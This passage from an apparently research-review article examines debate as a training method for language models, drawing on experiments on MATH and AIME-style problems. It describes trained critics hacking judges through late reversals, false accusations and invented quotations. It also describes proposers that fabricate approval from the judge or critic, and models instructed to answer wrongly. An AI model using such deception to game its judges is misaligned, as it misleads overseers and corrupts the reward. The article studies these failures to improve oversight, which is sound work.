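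The second tactic, which Wells and colleagues call a back-stab, appeared in the four-turn game, where the critic speaks twice. In its first turn, the critic agreed that the solution appeared correct, which left the proposer with nothing to rebut. In the last turn, when the proposer could no longer answer, the critic declared the solution incorrect. A careful reader would question the reversal, but the weak judge accepted the critic's final statement.

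Neither tactic is an obfuscated argument, because a competent reader can check these assertions. The final answer is right, and the critic names no step that fails. The rules gave the proposer no further turn after the reversal, so its silence is not evidence either way. A fresh copy of the Qwen model, asked whether the accusation is true, would be a fairer opponent. At the start of training, that model could recognise correct solutions almost without error.

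The modest decline in the Qwen judge's accuracy is more worrying than it looks, because the judge was as capable as the debaters and had the relevant knowledge. The trained critic still persuaded it to abandon some correct verdicts. Evidently, a judge that can check a solution won't always rely on its own check when a critic argues forcefully enough that the solution is wrong.

Some of the rejections may also reflect an unclear task. The researchers scored a solution by its final answer, but they asked the judge whether the solution was valid, with three possible verdicts. A solution of at most 768 tokens may well skip steps, so a judge could reach the right answer itself and still agree with the critic that the solution was not a complete proof. Wells and colleagues doubt whether they defined the three verdicts well, and think a better definition might reduce the hacking. An unclear task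 would not justify the critic's reversals in the last turn, when it called solutions incorrect after saying they looked correct.

### Why the proposer kept improving

Training can still improve the proposer when the judge is often wrong, as long as the judge favours correct solutions on average. Wells and colleagues note that even a proposer that is likely to lose has an incentive to give the best solution it can. Under the formula for the advantage, if a harsh critic lowers all eight rewards on a question equally, their average falls by the same amount and every advantage is unchanged.

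Verdicts of yes or no don't shift so evenly. For these, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what an unreliable judge does to training. Let TPR (the true positive rate) be the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts, and FPR (the false positive rate) the share of wrong solutions that it accepts. The difference,

J = TPR − FPR,

measures how well the verdicts separate the two. Suppose that a share p of the solutions to a question is wrong and that an accepted solution earns 1 and a rejected one 0. The average reward is then

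(1 − p) × TPR + p × FPR.

In a large group, subtracting this from TPR gives a correct solution an average advantage of pJ, and subtracting it from FPR gives a wrong one −(1 − p)J. The judge's overall acceptance rate cancels out, leaving only the difference between the two rates. As long as J is above zero, training makes correct solutions more common.

In this invented example, 80 of 100 solutions to a question are correct, and late in training the critic persuades the judge to reject three quarters of them.

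| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted (TPR) | 90% | 25% |
| Wrong solutions accepted (FPR) | 40% | 5% |
| Verdicts that are correct | 84% | 39% |
| Average reward | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| Average advantage of a correct solution | +0.10 | +0.04 |
| Average advantage of a wrong solution | −0.40 | −0.16 |

Judge accuracy has fallen by more than half, to well below 50%, and the proposer now loses about four debates in five. But the judge still accepts 25% of correct solutions and only 5% of wrong ones, so the update still favours correct solutions. The effect is weaker because J has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.2.

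Many training methods also divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Rad and colleagues found that the gap between correct and wrong solutions then becomes J divided by that standard deviation, so it still has the same sign as J. They then trained a small Qwen model to write Python programs using deliberately corrupted rewards. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. In their theoretical model, if J is positive, the judge's errors only slow learning, and accuracy eventually reaches the same level as with a perfect judge.

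Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, give an idea of how much verifier error a model can tolerate during training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on short programming problems where each group of solutions had a fixed probability of having all its test results inverted. With up to 20% of groups inverted, the average final score stayed within one percentage point of the score from training with correct results. At 30% it stayed within about two points, and at 40% it dropped substantially. The uncertainty was large enough that the true losses at the lower rates could be bigger.

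These experiments used random errors, whereas a trained critic produces errors on purpose. Plesner and colleagues replaced the program that ran the tests with language models that predicted the results. The best score during training was 0.87 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.70 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.90 when the program ran the tests. Each figure for a model judge comes from a single run, and the two judges differed in more than their error rates. But a language model tends to repeat its mistakes, and a proposer can learn to produce the particular wrong answers that the judge accepts. The judge may accept those answers more often than correct ones, even if it accepts few wrong answers overall.

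The proposer's progress in the debate runs suggests that the judge still accepted correct solutions more often than wrong ones on at least some questions. The judge may have noticed some errors by itself, and a critique is probably more convincing when it points to a real mistake. However, the rules don't guarantee this result. If the critic becomes equally persuasive against every solution, J falls to zero and the proposer learns nothing about correctness from the verdicts. If the critic finds correct solutions easier to discredit, perhaps because they are longer and have more steps to criticize, J would become negative and training would make the proposer worse.

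The proposer also stops learning if the critic wins too often. When the judge rejects all eight solutions to a question, all eight rewards equal their average and every advantage is zero. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, notes that groups with identical rewards give no learning signal and are common even when the verdicts are correct. In the invented example, the chance that the judge rejects all eight solutions late in training is 0.79⁸, or 15%. If the judge accepted only one solution in 50, the chance would be 0.98⁸, or 85%, and the proposer would learn nothing from most debates.

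In preliminary runs at Google DeepMind, Kenton and colleagues found that when they did not limit the length of the critiques, the critic hacked the judge and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. Wells and colleagues did limit critique length, though fairly loosely, and their runs may have been too short for the same thing to happen. So the rise in proposer accuracy in their experiment doesn't mean that a corrupted judge is harmless, because the damage can take a while to reach the proposer.

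### A reward for rejection and the last word

Wells and colleagues blame the rules of the game more than the models. The critic earns its reward only when the judge rejects the solution, so it gains nothing by admitting that a solution is good. It also speaks last in both games, so the proposer can't answer its final accusation. Wells and colleagues saw the same behaviour with both judges and expect it with other models and questions.

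Instructions are unlikely to solve the problem. The prompts already contained a note about seeking the truth, although the researchers did not test its effect. Kenton and colleagues went further and told their critic to be an "Honest Broker" that confirms correct solutions. During training the reward overrode this instruction, and the critic ended up behaving just like one told to attack.

One fix that Wells and colleagues propose is to penalize the critic heavily if the proposer can show that a critique is spurious. This would give the critic a reason to be accurate, but if the same weak judge decides whether a critique is spurious, the proposer could win by confidently dismissing valid criticism. The penalty would work best for accusations that a program can check, such as that a quotation is invented or a calculation is wrong, but the critic in this experiment mostly avoided such specific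 claims.

The other proposal is to have both players write their final statements at the same time. The critic could then no longer tailor its attack to the proposer's last statement. But it could still agree in its first turn and save its condemnation for the last, and the proposer would have to defend itself against an accusation it had not yet seen. A rule against new objections in the final turn would address this tactic more directly. Giving the proposer the last word would too, but Arcadia Alignment's rebuttal round had mixed results, so this change may only let the proposer mislead the judge instead of the critic doing so.

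Wells and colleagues leave open whether such changes will produce a sound game or whether each will only lead to a subtler trick. The critic also may not need repair, since only the proposer's first answer matters after training. Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible regardless of guilt, and accept that it may lie as long as the proposer's answers become correct and aligned. They see the critic's advantage of answering last as partly desirable, because it forces the proposer to write solutions that can withstand any criticism.

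This argument holds only while the attacks hurt wrong solutions more than correct ones. A critic that makes the same accusation against every solution gives the proposer no incentive to be right, and may give it an incentive to write whatever the accusation affects least. In self-play, the model that learns to make false accusations is usually also the one that will later answer users. Wells and colleagues did not measure whether its honesty changed outside the debates. They say they would have liked to measure honesty but found it hard to define precisely.

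They do suggest a way to notice the problem on tasks where most answers are unknown. A developer could regularly include some questions with known answers and track how often the judge is right about them. In the four-turn run with the weak judge, this check would have revealed the problem after about 50 steps, while the proposer's solutions were still improving.

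## Reinforcement learning at larger scale with a critic held to a word limit

In the experiment on MATH, the critic won by condemning correct solutions in harsh, repetitive language. Kenton and colleagues ran a larger experiment at Google DeepMind in 2026, in which the critic lost reward if it exceeded a word limit of at most 150 words. The judge could tell correct solutions from wrong ones for much longer than it could without a critic, and the proposer's answers became more accurate and stayed that way. These results depended on the word limit. Without it, the critic won almost every debate.

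### A judge that reasons and votes eight times

A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both proposer and critic. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller public model that stayed fixed. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. The researchers used half of the problems for training and half for validation.

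The judge solved 67% of the validation problems on its own. The debater started slightly below that level and overtook the judge after a little training. The judge could still work out the answer to many problems and compare it with the debater's, so the experiment mostly tests whether debate can keep a fairly good judge from being fooled.

In the basic game, the proposer writes a solution, the critic replies, and the judge decides whether the final answer is correct. The critic can reason privately at any length before it replies. The judge has instructions to ignore persuasive language and to remember that the critic's task is to find flaws even in a correct solution.

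The judge reasons and votes on each debate eight times independently. The proposer's reward is the share of votes it wins, and the critic gets the rest. If the proposer wins six votes, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. Averaging eight votes makes the reward less noisy and probably makes groups with identical rewards rarer.

### How one batch trains both roles

Because proposer and critic are the same model with different instructions, each batch has to train it in both roles. For each problem, the training program picks one turn of the debate at random. The model writes everything before that turn only once. At the chosen turn it writes several independent versions, and the debate continues separately from each one to its own verdict. Only the texts written at the chosen turn affect the update. Kenton and colleagues call this method prefix-then-diverge.

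If the program picks the first turn, the model writes several solutions, and each gets one critique and eight votes. If it picks the second turn, the model writes one solution and several critiques of it. In an invented example, three critiques of the same wrong solution leave the proposer with six, five and one of the eight votes. The critic's rewards are 0.25, 0.375 and 0.875, so training favours the third critique. Because all three critiques attack the same solution, the difference in reward can't come from one solution being easier to attack than another. The branching rollouts at NYU served the same purpose.

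Each solution receives only one critique, however. Averaging the judge's eight votes smooths out the judge's inconsistency but not the critic's, so a good solution can lose reward because its critique happened to be unusually effective.

Only about half of each batch trained the model to write solutions, and the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable. Debate therefore took longer than the judge-only baseline to reach its best accuracy.

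### A higher peak that lasted

| Training | Runs | Peak validation accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge-only baseline | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Debate (solution and critique) | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Verifiable rewards | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Before rounding, debate recovered

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67

of the gap between the baseline and the approximate upper limit set by verifiable rewards, or about 45%.

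The two methods differed more over the course of training than in their peak accuracy. The judge-only baseline showed judge hacking. Its accuracy rose and then declined while the reward kept climbing, and the judge's MCC, which measures how well its verdicts separate correct answers from wrong ones, fell steadily. In debate, the reward rose less, the MCC held up for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak.

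Kenton and colleagues consider this stability more useful than the two-point gain. Developers who know the correct answers can stop the baseline at its peak, but then they don't need a model judge. Developers who don't know the answers can't tell from the rising reward that accuracy has started to fall. The researchers suspect that the higher peak results from the stability, because the model spends longer learning mathematics before persuasion becomes the easier way to gain reward, but they have not tested this.

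They also checked when the two players stopped improving. A player's win rate in self-play can't show this, because it stays level if both sides improve at the same pace, so the researchers matched proposers with critics from slightly earlier and later in training. Against a fixed critic, the proposer improved for about the first 40% of the run. The critic improved for roughly the first 25%. After that the results were fairly stable, with no sign of the players cycling through strategies that beat one another in turn. Validation accuracy also levelled off at about 40%, still short of what verifiable rewards achieved, and the researchers don't know why.

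### How certain the two-point difference is

Kenton and colleagues estimate a 0.9987 probability that debate has the higher peak accuracy, but warn that this figure is overconfident. To calculate it, they pooled the runs of each method and counted the correct answers, k, among the n answers given around each run's peak. They modelled each method's accuracy with a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution, drew 100,000 values from each, and counted how often debate's value was higher.

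This calculation treats every answer as independent, but the model answered the same questions several times, and whether an answer is correct depends mostly on how hard the question is. The reported intervals correspond to about 6,600 answers for debate and 9,600 for the baseline. If, because of the repetition, these answers held only a quarter as much information as the same number of independent ones, the probability would drop to about 93%.

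Pooling also hides differences between runs. The three baseline runs differed only in their random seed, while the debate group combined runs with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words and a fourth run with different instructions for the critic. Kenton and colleagues justify the pooling by pointing out that the debate runs had similar peaks and varied about as much as the baseline runs. But there were only seven runs. Even if all four debate runs had beaten all three baseline runs, two equally good methods would produce that result by chance once in 35 times.

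The 45% figure is even less certain, because the upper limit comes from a single run. If we vary that limit across its 95% interval and hold the other two values fixed, the share of the gap recovered ranges from about a third to two thirds.

The evidence that a critic slows judge hacking is stronger because it comes from the whole course of training rather than a small difference at the peak. In their post on the paper, Kenton and colleagues report that a model trained alone on a model judge's verdicts learned to hack the judge in every set-up they tried.

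### What the proposer learned without a critic

The judge-only proposer learned to write approving comments into its solutions in the name of the judge or the absent critic. It also adopted an authoritative tone, relied on mathematical shortcuts, and sometimes declared the problem flawed. It was impersonating the judge or critic in about 90% of its outputs by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The proposer's instructions mention both a judge and an opponent called Bob, which may have prompted the impersonation.

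The judge became more superficial at the same time. Its written explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and it tended to repeat the proposer's steps and accept unjustified assumptions.

One of the published transcripts concerns a boss who, during the day, puts nine letters, numbered in order of delivery, one by one on top of a secretary's pile. Whenever there is time, the secretary types the top letter. At lunch, the secretary says that letter 8 is already done. In how many orders might the secretary type the remaining letters after lunch?

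The proposer reasoned that any selection of letters 1 to 7 could still be in the pile. Letter 9 then arrives on top, and the secretary works down the pile. Each of the seven letters may or may not be there, so there are 2⁷ = 128 selections, and each gives one order.

The first step is right, but the second ignores two possibilities. Letter 9 may have arrived before lunch and already been typed, or it may arrive later in the afternoon, when some of the other letters are gone. Suppose that letters 2 and 5 remain. The possible orders are then

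- 5, 2 (letter 9 is already done)
- 9, 5, 2
- 5, 9, 2
- 5, 2, 9.

The proposer counted only the second. In general, if k of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can take any of k + 1 places among them or be absent, which gives k + 2 orders. There are C(7, k) ways to choose which k letters remain, so the total is

Σ C(7, k)(k + 2) = 2 × 128 + 7 × 64 = 704, summed over k from 0 to 7.

The 7 × 64 arises because each of the seven letters appears in 64 of the 128 selections. *1988 AIME Problem 15*, the original version of the problem, has the same answer.

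Any competent critic could refute the proposer in one sentence: "If letters 2 and 5 remain, letter 9 may arrive after the secretary has typed letter 5." But this game had no critic, and the proposer made one up. In its solution, the proposer concludes "Easy win" after "Bob" approves every step and finds no flaws and the "Judge" calls the logic clean.

The real judge accepted 128. It explained that the secretary types the remaining letters from top to bottom, "followed by letter 9", but the proposer had put letter 9 first. The judge had therefore described a second valid order for the same pile, which disproves the answer, without noticing that it differed from the proposer's.

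### Why hacking spreads so easily

Kenton and colleagues found signs that tricks learned on some questions also work on others. With verifiable rewards, the model's reward was much higher on the training problems than on the validation problems. With a model judge, the difference was much smaller, both in debate and in the baseline.

When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, this contrast became sharper, and the baseline hacked the judge sooner. Skill at persuading a judge evidently carries over to new problems more easily than skill at solving them. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge makes the same exploitable errors on many kinds of questions, while mathematical skills are more specific. If they are right, training on a few questions where the judge is easy to fool could teach the model to fool it on many others.

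The researchers also tried two ways to help the judge without adding an opponent. In the first, the judge chose the better of two solutions. The model hacked the judge faster than in the ordinary baseline, because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness. In the second, the proposer had to break its solution into short numbered steps that the judge could check one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly, perhaps because the format took effort away from the mathematics. Since both of these obvious improvements made the baseline worse, it is a fairer comparison than it might seem.

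### What the critic learned to say

When a critic took part, the proposer no longer showed the baseline's hacking behaviour late in training, although it still relied on shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. Kenton and colleagues don't have a full explanation, but an invented endorsement from "Bob" presumably helps the proposer less when the real critic speaks next and contradicts it.

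The critic developed two main approaches. It pointed out steps that the proposer had really skipped or claims that it had not justified, which the judge found convincing. It also complained about ambiguous wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Such complaints sometimes won a few of the eight votes but rarely a majority. Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct. Later it rarely did, even under the "Honest Broker" instructions. (The reward likewise overrode an instruction to the proposer to give wrong answers.)

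A published debate from 65% of the way through training, with the critic limited to 100 words, shows the critic at its best. The proposer had to minimize the product of two sums that add up to 8. It wrote the first sum as E = a + b + c, where a, b and c are positive numbers whose product is 1. The product to minimize is then E(8 − E).

The numbers a, b and c are the roots of a cubic equation that depends on E. A cubic has three different real roots only if its curve turns twice. The proposer correctly derived from this that E is at least (√105 − 3)/2, or about 3.62. It then assumed that E could equal this bound and gave the resulting product, about 15.86, as the minimum.

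The critic correctly replied that E can't reach this value, because the cubic would then have only one real root. At the bound, the curve no longer turns, so all three roots would have to be equal. Their product is 1, so each root would be 1 and E would be 3. The true minimum is 22√11 − 57, or about 15.97, so the wrong answer was off by less than 1%.

The judge wrote several pages on this problem without finding the true minimum, but it was able to check the critic's claim and ruled for the critic. This is how debate should work, with the judge settling the question by checking one narrow claim that is easier than the problem itself. The letter problem would have been easier for a critic, since its flaw takes no algebra to see.

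In another published debate, the proposer correctly solved a problem about logarithms, but the critic claimed that the proposer had contradicted itself by treating a special case separately. The judge checked the algebra, found that the proposer had handled the special case properly, and accepted the solution. A short, false objection could therefore fail to persuade this judge, but the transcripts are selected examples and don't show how often each outcome occurred.

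In their post, Kenton and colleagues report that the critic used bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge rule against a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw", which they regard as an attempt to hack the judge. The critic became more aggressive with the 150-word limit and could occasionally dominate the game, though the proposer's accuracy remained stable.

Training the critic seems to have been necessary. In preliminary runs with a critic that didn't learn, debate did no better than the judge-only baseline, and sometimes worse. The best-of-n experiments on code, puzzles and proofs had suggested instead that a plain critic provides nearly all of the benefit. Both findings may be right, because a proposer in training can gradually learn what a fixed critic overlooks. But Kenton and colleagues give no figures for the preliminary runs and mention them together with runs that allowed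 draws, so they are weak evidence that the critic must be trained.

### A weaker judge and a chance to reply

To see how much the results depended on the judge, the researchers weakened it and repeated the experiment. They switched off its reasoning and limited its visible answer to fewer than 50 words, so it was unlikely to solve the problems itself.

This judge was easy to mislead. The critic mostly bluffed, inventing quotations and falsely claiming misreadings, and the real errors it found were usually copying mistakes. The judge's MCC was much less stable than in debates with the standard judge, but more stable than in the weakened judge-only baseline.

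Adding a rebuttal by the proposer partly made up for the weakened judge. The judge's MCC was most stable with a rebuttal, less so with only a critique, and least stable with neither. The proposer's accuracy was likewise highest with a rebuttal and lowest with neither. With a rebuttal, the proposer trained under the weakened judge reached almost the same accuracy as the one trained under the standard judge without a rebuttal. Rebuttals did not help the standard judge, which agrees with the finding in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that opening statements alone worked as well as longer debates.

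With a rebuttal, the weakened judge's MCC started lower than the standard judge's but declined at about the same rate. Kenton and colleagues infer that how fast MCC declines may matter more for accuracy than how high it is. This fits Rad and colleagues' theory, in which a weak judge merely slows learning, provided it still favours correct solutions.

It is less clear why rebuttals helped. The proposer answered the critic with capitals, bold type and accusations of its own rather than a calm correction. The judge still paid more attention to mathematical details than it had after a critique alone. Perhaps two opposing accusations made it recheck the solution, whereas it had treated a single unanswered accusation as sufficient. The researchers call the result a tentative point in favour of longer debates, and say they had hoped for better behaviour from both players.

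The published example of a rebuttal does little to settle the matter. The critic asked the judge to look carefully at the proposer's use of a derivative but didn't say what was wrong with it. One version of the critic's instructions recommended doing this when the critic couldn't find an error. The proposer replied that its derivative was standard and correct, and the judge accepted the solution. The judge might have rejected a criticism with no content even without the reply.

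### What the word limit costs

Kenton and colleagues attribute the critic's dominance when it had no word limit to verbosity bias, a tendency of model judges to favour longer texts. They now believe that debate training with current models leads to judge hacking by default unless the rules restrict the players. The main qualification to their positive result is that the game stayed balanced only because the experimenters had found a rule, the word limit, that removed the critic's easiest way to win. The opposing rewards did not keep the critic honest.

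A critique or rebuttal that exceeds the word limit loses reward in proportion to the excess, but the solution has no limit. The limit may have worked partly because a short critique has room for about one accusation, which the judge can check. A long critique could contain a dozen, and the judge would have to believe only one of them for the critic to win.

The drawback of the word limit is that some real errors take more than 150 words to explain. Kenton and colleagues worry that the judge could miss subtle flaws that the critic had no room to explain. The results don't show that this happened. Runs with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words reached similar accuracy, so the shortest limit apparently left enough room for the criticisms that mattered. But these were contest problems, where a wrong answer often comes from one bad step that can be explained in a sentence or two, as in both examples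 above. An error in a long research argument, or in the interaction between distant parts of a large program, may need much more explanation.

A length limit could create a problem similar to an obfuscated argument. The honest critic would know where the flaw is but couldn't show it within the limit. The proposer, with no limit on its own text, would have an incentive to make errors that take many words to explain. A developer who raises the limit risks letting the critic win by length again. A judge strong enough not to be swayed by a critique's length would avoid this trade-off. Other rules might too, but Kenton and colleagues have not found one yet.

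### Convincing the judge of the truth

A critic in debate is rewarded only for defeating the proposer. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues tested what it would learn if it were rewarded for helping the judge instead. They kept the proposer fixed and used the correct answers to train only the critic. In one version, the critic had to say whether a solution was correct, and it learned to do this reasonably well on new problems. In the other, it was rewarded only when the judge reached the correct verdict, and it improved slowly.

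The model could therefore learn to recognize wrong solutions, but had trouble persuading the judge that they were wrong. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts may be too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may too rarely revise its initial assessment, but they did not investigate which explanation was right.

A truthful critic also has a harder task than the usual critic. In ordinary debate, the critic always argues that the solution is wrong, and any weakness in the judge can help it. A truthful critic has to defend correct solutions and attack wrong ones, so if it uses a trick that makes the judge reject more solutions, it loses as much on the correct ones as it gains on the wrong ones. It can improve only on problems the judge would otherwise get wrong, and the judge may be hardest to persuade on those.

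Another difficulty is that the judge is instructed to decide whether the final answer is correct. A wrong step doesn't prove the answer wrong, because the proposer may have reached the right number by accident. A judge that accepts the critic's objection may therefore still have to solve the problem itself before voting, which removes some of the theoretical advantage of checking only one disputed step.

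These results help explain why debate stopped short of the accuracy achieved with verifiable rewards. If the critic finds an error but can't convince the judge, the error goes unpunished. The results also suggest that changing the critic's incentives would not be enough to fix debate, because even an honest critic has to explain the error in a way the judge understands. However, the rewards in the two versions aren't directly comparable, and the researchers did not examine the transcripts in detail.

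### Why the result differs from the MATH experiment

The MATH experiment ended with a misled judge, while the judge in the larger experiment remained largely reliable. The two experiments differed in many ways at once.

| | MATH experiment | Google DeepMind experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Mostly within the debater's ability at the start | Room to improve at solving and criticizing |
| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B, or the debater's own model | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, eight votes |
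| Question to the judge | Is the solution valid? (three verdicts) | Is the final answer correct? (two verdicts) |
| Limit on a critique | 768 tokens, about 550 words | 50 to 150 words |
| Limit on private reasoning | 768 tokens | None for the critic |
| Last speaker | Critic | Critic, or proposer after a rebuttal |

Kenton and colleagues emphasize the difficulty of the problems and the strength of their models. Difficulty could affect the critic as well as the proposer, because if nearly all solutions are correct, the critic has few real errors to find and can earn reward almost only by making false accusations. Google DeepMind's proposer still got about a quarter of the problems wrong at its peak, so the critic could win a fair number of debates by pointing out real errors.

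DeepMind's own variations on its experiment point to the word limit and the strength of the judge as other causes. The critic dominated when the word limit was removed, and the bluffing returned when the judge was weakened, although neither change made the problems any easier. The critic on MATH could write several times as much and, in the runs where it did most damage, faced a much weaker judge. Its back-stab, a late reversal after initial agreement, also required a second turn, which the DeepMind critic never had.

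The critics in both experiments therefore had the same tendency, and their success depended on the judge and the rules. No one has yet tested these factors separately, for example by repeating the MATH runs with a 100-word limit on the critic. That would cost a few hundred dollars by the earlier estimate and show whether the limit alone would protect a weak judge.

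## Whether any trained debater produced arguments that are hard to refute

None of the experiments has shown a trained debater winning with an obfuscated argument, meaning a false argument whose flaw an equally able honest opponent cannot find within its budget. A careful reader could usually find the flaw in the winning false arguments that researchers published. But no experiment tested for obfuscation directly, and most used tasks that leave little room for it.

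The question matters in practice as well as in theory. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the paper on the weak-judge experiments with untrained critics, points out that researchers have already sketched a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) based on debate training. That safety case depends on debate supplying a trustworthy reward and on an assumption about obfuscated arguments.

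Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model to write wrong solutions that a smaller model would accept. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained models on a form of debate that its inventors designed to prevent obfuscation.

| Study | Tactic for a false claim | What refutes it | Could the study have detected an obfuscated argument? |
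|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Selective quotation | The line left out | In part: they reviewed every wrong human verdict, but did not try a better opponent |
| Kenton, Siegel and colleagues | Faulty logic, or a convenient reading of an ambiguous question | A check of the inference, or a clearer question | In part: they read 24 transcripts |
| Reedi and colleagues | Lies and invented data | The story | No: they tracked ratings and accuracy |
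| Radhakrishnan | Conceding the other answer's appeal, or real quotations out of context | The rest of the passage | No: he read about 30 debates to see what the debater had learned |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Not separated from tactics for true answers | Unknown | No |
| Arcadia Alignment | Miscalculated counterexamples from the critic | Redoing the arithmetic or running the program | In part: automatic checks identified the wrong solutions, but nobody retested the critics |
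| Wells and colleagues | Condemning correct solutions, sometimes only in the last turn | Asking which step fails | Hardly: the solutions were short and mostly correct |
| Kenton and colleagues | Unjustified assumptions and invented approval from the proposer, invented quotations from the critic | A counterexample or a text search | In part: they had reference answers and read transcripts |
| Kirchner and colleagues | One subtle mistake among sound steps | Checking each part of the solution | Largely: GPT-4 scored the parts separately |
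| Guan and Hou | None learned | Nothing to refute | No |

Barnes and Christiano observed that almost any step the judge checks in an obfuscated argument is correct. The tactics in the table look different because the judge can expose an invented quotation with a single check, and a critic that condemns a solution without naming a fault gives the judge no steps to check.

The closest cases to obfuscation were those in which the honest side struggled to prove its point. Some of Khan and colleagues' debaters could not find a decisive quotation, and one of Arcadia Alignment's critics could not demonstrate a real flaw in a program. Nothing in the transcripts suggests that the other side had learned to create these difficulties.

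### No study counted the flaws that opponents missed

No study in the table gave fresh copies of the debater the false arguments that had won debates and counted how often the copies missed the flaw. One reason is that the test would take time and expertise. Benchmarks normally record only whether the final answer is right, so somebody would first have to mark where each long solution goes wrong.

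Some studies measured something similar to how hard an argument is to refute. *When does debate help a weak judge?* compared how well the critic and the judge could tell wrong solutions from correct ones. But an honest critic facing an obfuscated argument can tell that the conclusion is wrong without being able to find the faulty step, so it could classify every solution correctly and still lose every debate about the wrong ones.

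The critic that Kenton and colleagues trained on the correct answers could recognize wrong solutions but could hardly convince the judge that they were wrong. This could be because the solutions obscured their errors or because the judge was hard to persuade. The second explanation seems more likely, because the proposer was frozen and could not learn to hide its errors from this critic. Counting how often the critic identified the real mistake would have distinguished the two explanations.

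Another possible sign of obfuscation is a judge who cannot decide. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the NYU study with human debaters, raises the possibility that on some questions the best play by both sides would produce arguments too complex for the judge and end in a stalemate. Radhakrishnan's framework at Anthropic let a debate go undecided if neither side presented a complete, convincing case, so that the judge would not have to rule on an argument it could not follow. Kenton and colleagues allowed draws in preliminary debate runs, but those runs did no better than the judge-only baseline. In their main runs, the closest equivalent to a stalemate would be an even split among the judge's eight votes, although a split could equally come from a quibble about wording.

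An experiment on sincerity suggests that rating arguments one by one is no substitute for having an opponent answer them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, 2025) asked four chat models that had not been trained to debate for their views on moral dilemmas and contested opinions. They kept 145 questions on which the models' views stayed the same when the wording changed, then had each model argue for and against its own view.

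All four models won more often when they defended their stated beliefs. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments by the same model on the same question, it tended to prefer the one against the model's stated belief, which it rated clearer and more relevant. The models also cited more evidence when they argued against their stated beliefs.

The advantage for sincere arguments is less certain than it looks. In simultaneous debates, the judge chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whichever models were arguing. If the judge tended to share the debaters' views, sincere arguments would have won even when both sides argued equally well. The questions also had no correct answers, so the results apply to insincere arguments, which are not necessarily false.

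### Which tasks leave room for a hidden flaw

A debate over a story leaves very little room for arguments that are hard to refute, since the honest side can usually answer even a long argument with a quotation. Short mathematics leaves only a little more. A contest solution may have ten or twenty steps, and a critic that can reason privately can redo each one with about as much effort as the proposer spent writing it. The difficulty of checking the steps matters more than their number. Barnes and Christiano's factoring argument has only two claims, yet the honest debater can't tell which is false. A dishonest debater needs steps that neither side can check with reasonable effort, and a conclusion that depends on all of them. Such steps are easier to find and hide in a long chain of reasoning.

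A critic can refute the claim that a program is correct by giving one input on which it produces the wrong output, even if nobody knows which line is responsible. If the rules allow this direct refutation and the judge can follow it, the critic doesn't have to search the argument for the flaw. This can make such claims easier to refute than the difficulty of finding bugs would suggest, since even experts can search for a bug for days. But finding such an input can also be hard, especially for a critic that cannot run the program.

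Researchers choose tasks with checkable answers because they need to measure accuracy. This biases the evidence, because a direct refutation is more likely to exist on such tasks. In the cases that worry Barnes and Christiano most, such as arguments about physics built on plausible intermediate claims, there may be no way to settle the question without going through the argument.

According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, debate has little to add on tasks simple enough that ordinary training from human feedback already works well, but training with debate can't get started on tasks too complex for current systems. Any test for obfuscation therefore needs a task between these extremes, with arguments long enough to hide a flaw and debaters able to write them.

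### A proposer with instructions to answer wrongly

In one experiment, Kenton and colleagues instructed the proposer to give a wrong final answer and left the judge's instructions unchanged. They did this with and without a critic.

At first the proposer followed the instruction to give wrong answers, but did it badly. Its arguments had unexplained leaps and omissions, and its working did not support its final answers. Sometimes it revealed the instruction to the judge, with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Its accuracy at the start was much lower than in the normal runs.

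Training pushed the proposer back to correct answers. With the standard judge, peak accuracy was close to that of the normal runs, with or without a critic, and debate was still more stable. Late in training, the proposer's behaviour was indistinguishable from that of one with ordinary instructions. Kenton and colleagues suggest that ignoring the instruction and solving the problem was the easier way to win.

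With the weakened judge and no critic, the proposer's accuracy rose from its low starting point before judge hacking began, and the hacking developed more slowly than in the normal run. The researchers attribute this to the model spending about the first 20% of training unlearning the instruction. By then its reward was already high, so it had less to gain from fooling the judge.

Again with the weakened judge, they also tried instructing the critic to steer the judge to the wrong verdict by defending wrong solutions and attacking correct ones. Early on, the critic did this badly. It complained vaguely about the wording of the problem, and it often missed obvious errors or accepted plainly flawed mathematics. Later it invented arithmetic errors and frequently bluffed. The judge believed it and became less reliable than in debates with normal instructions, but the proposer's peak accuracy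 was roughly the same as in those debates.

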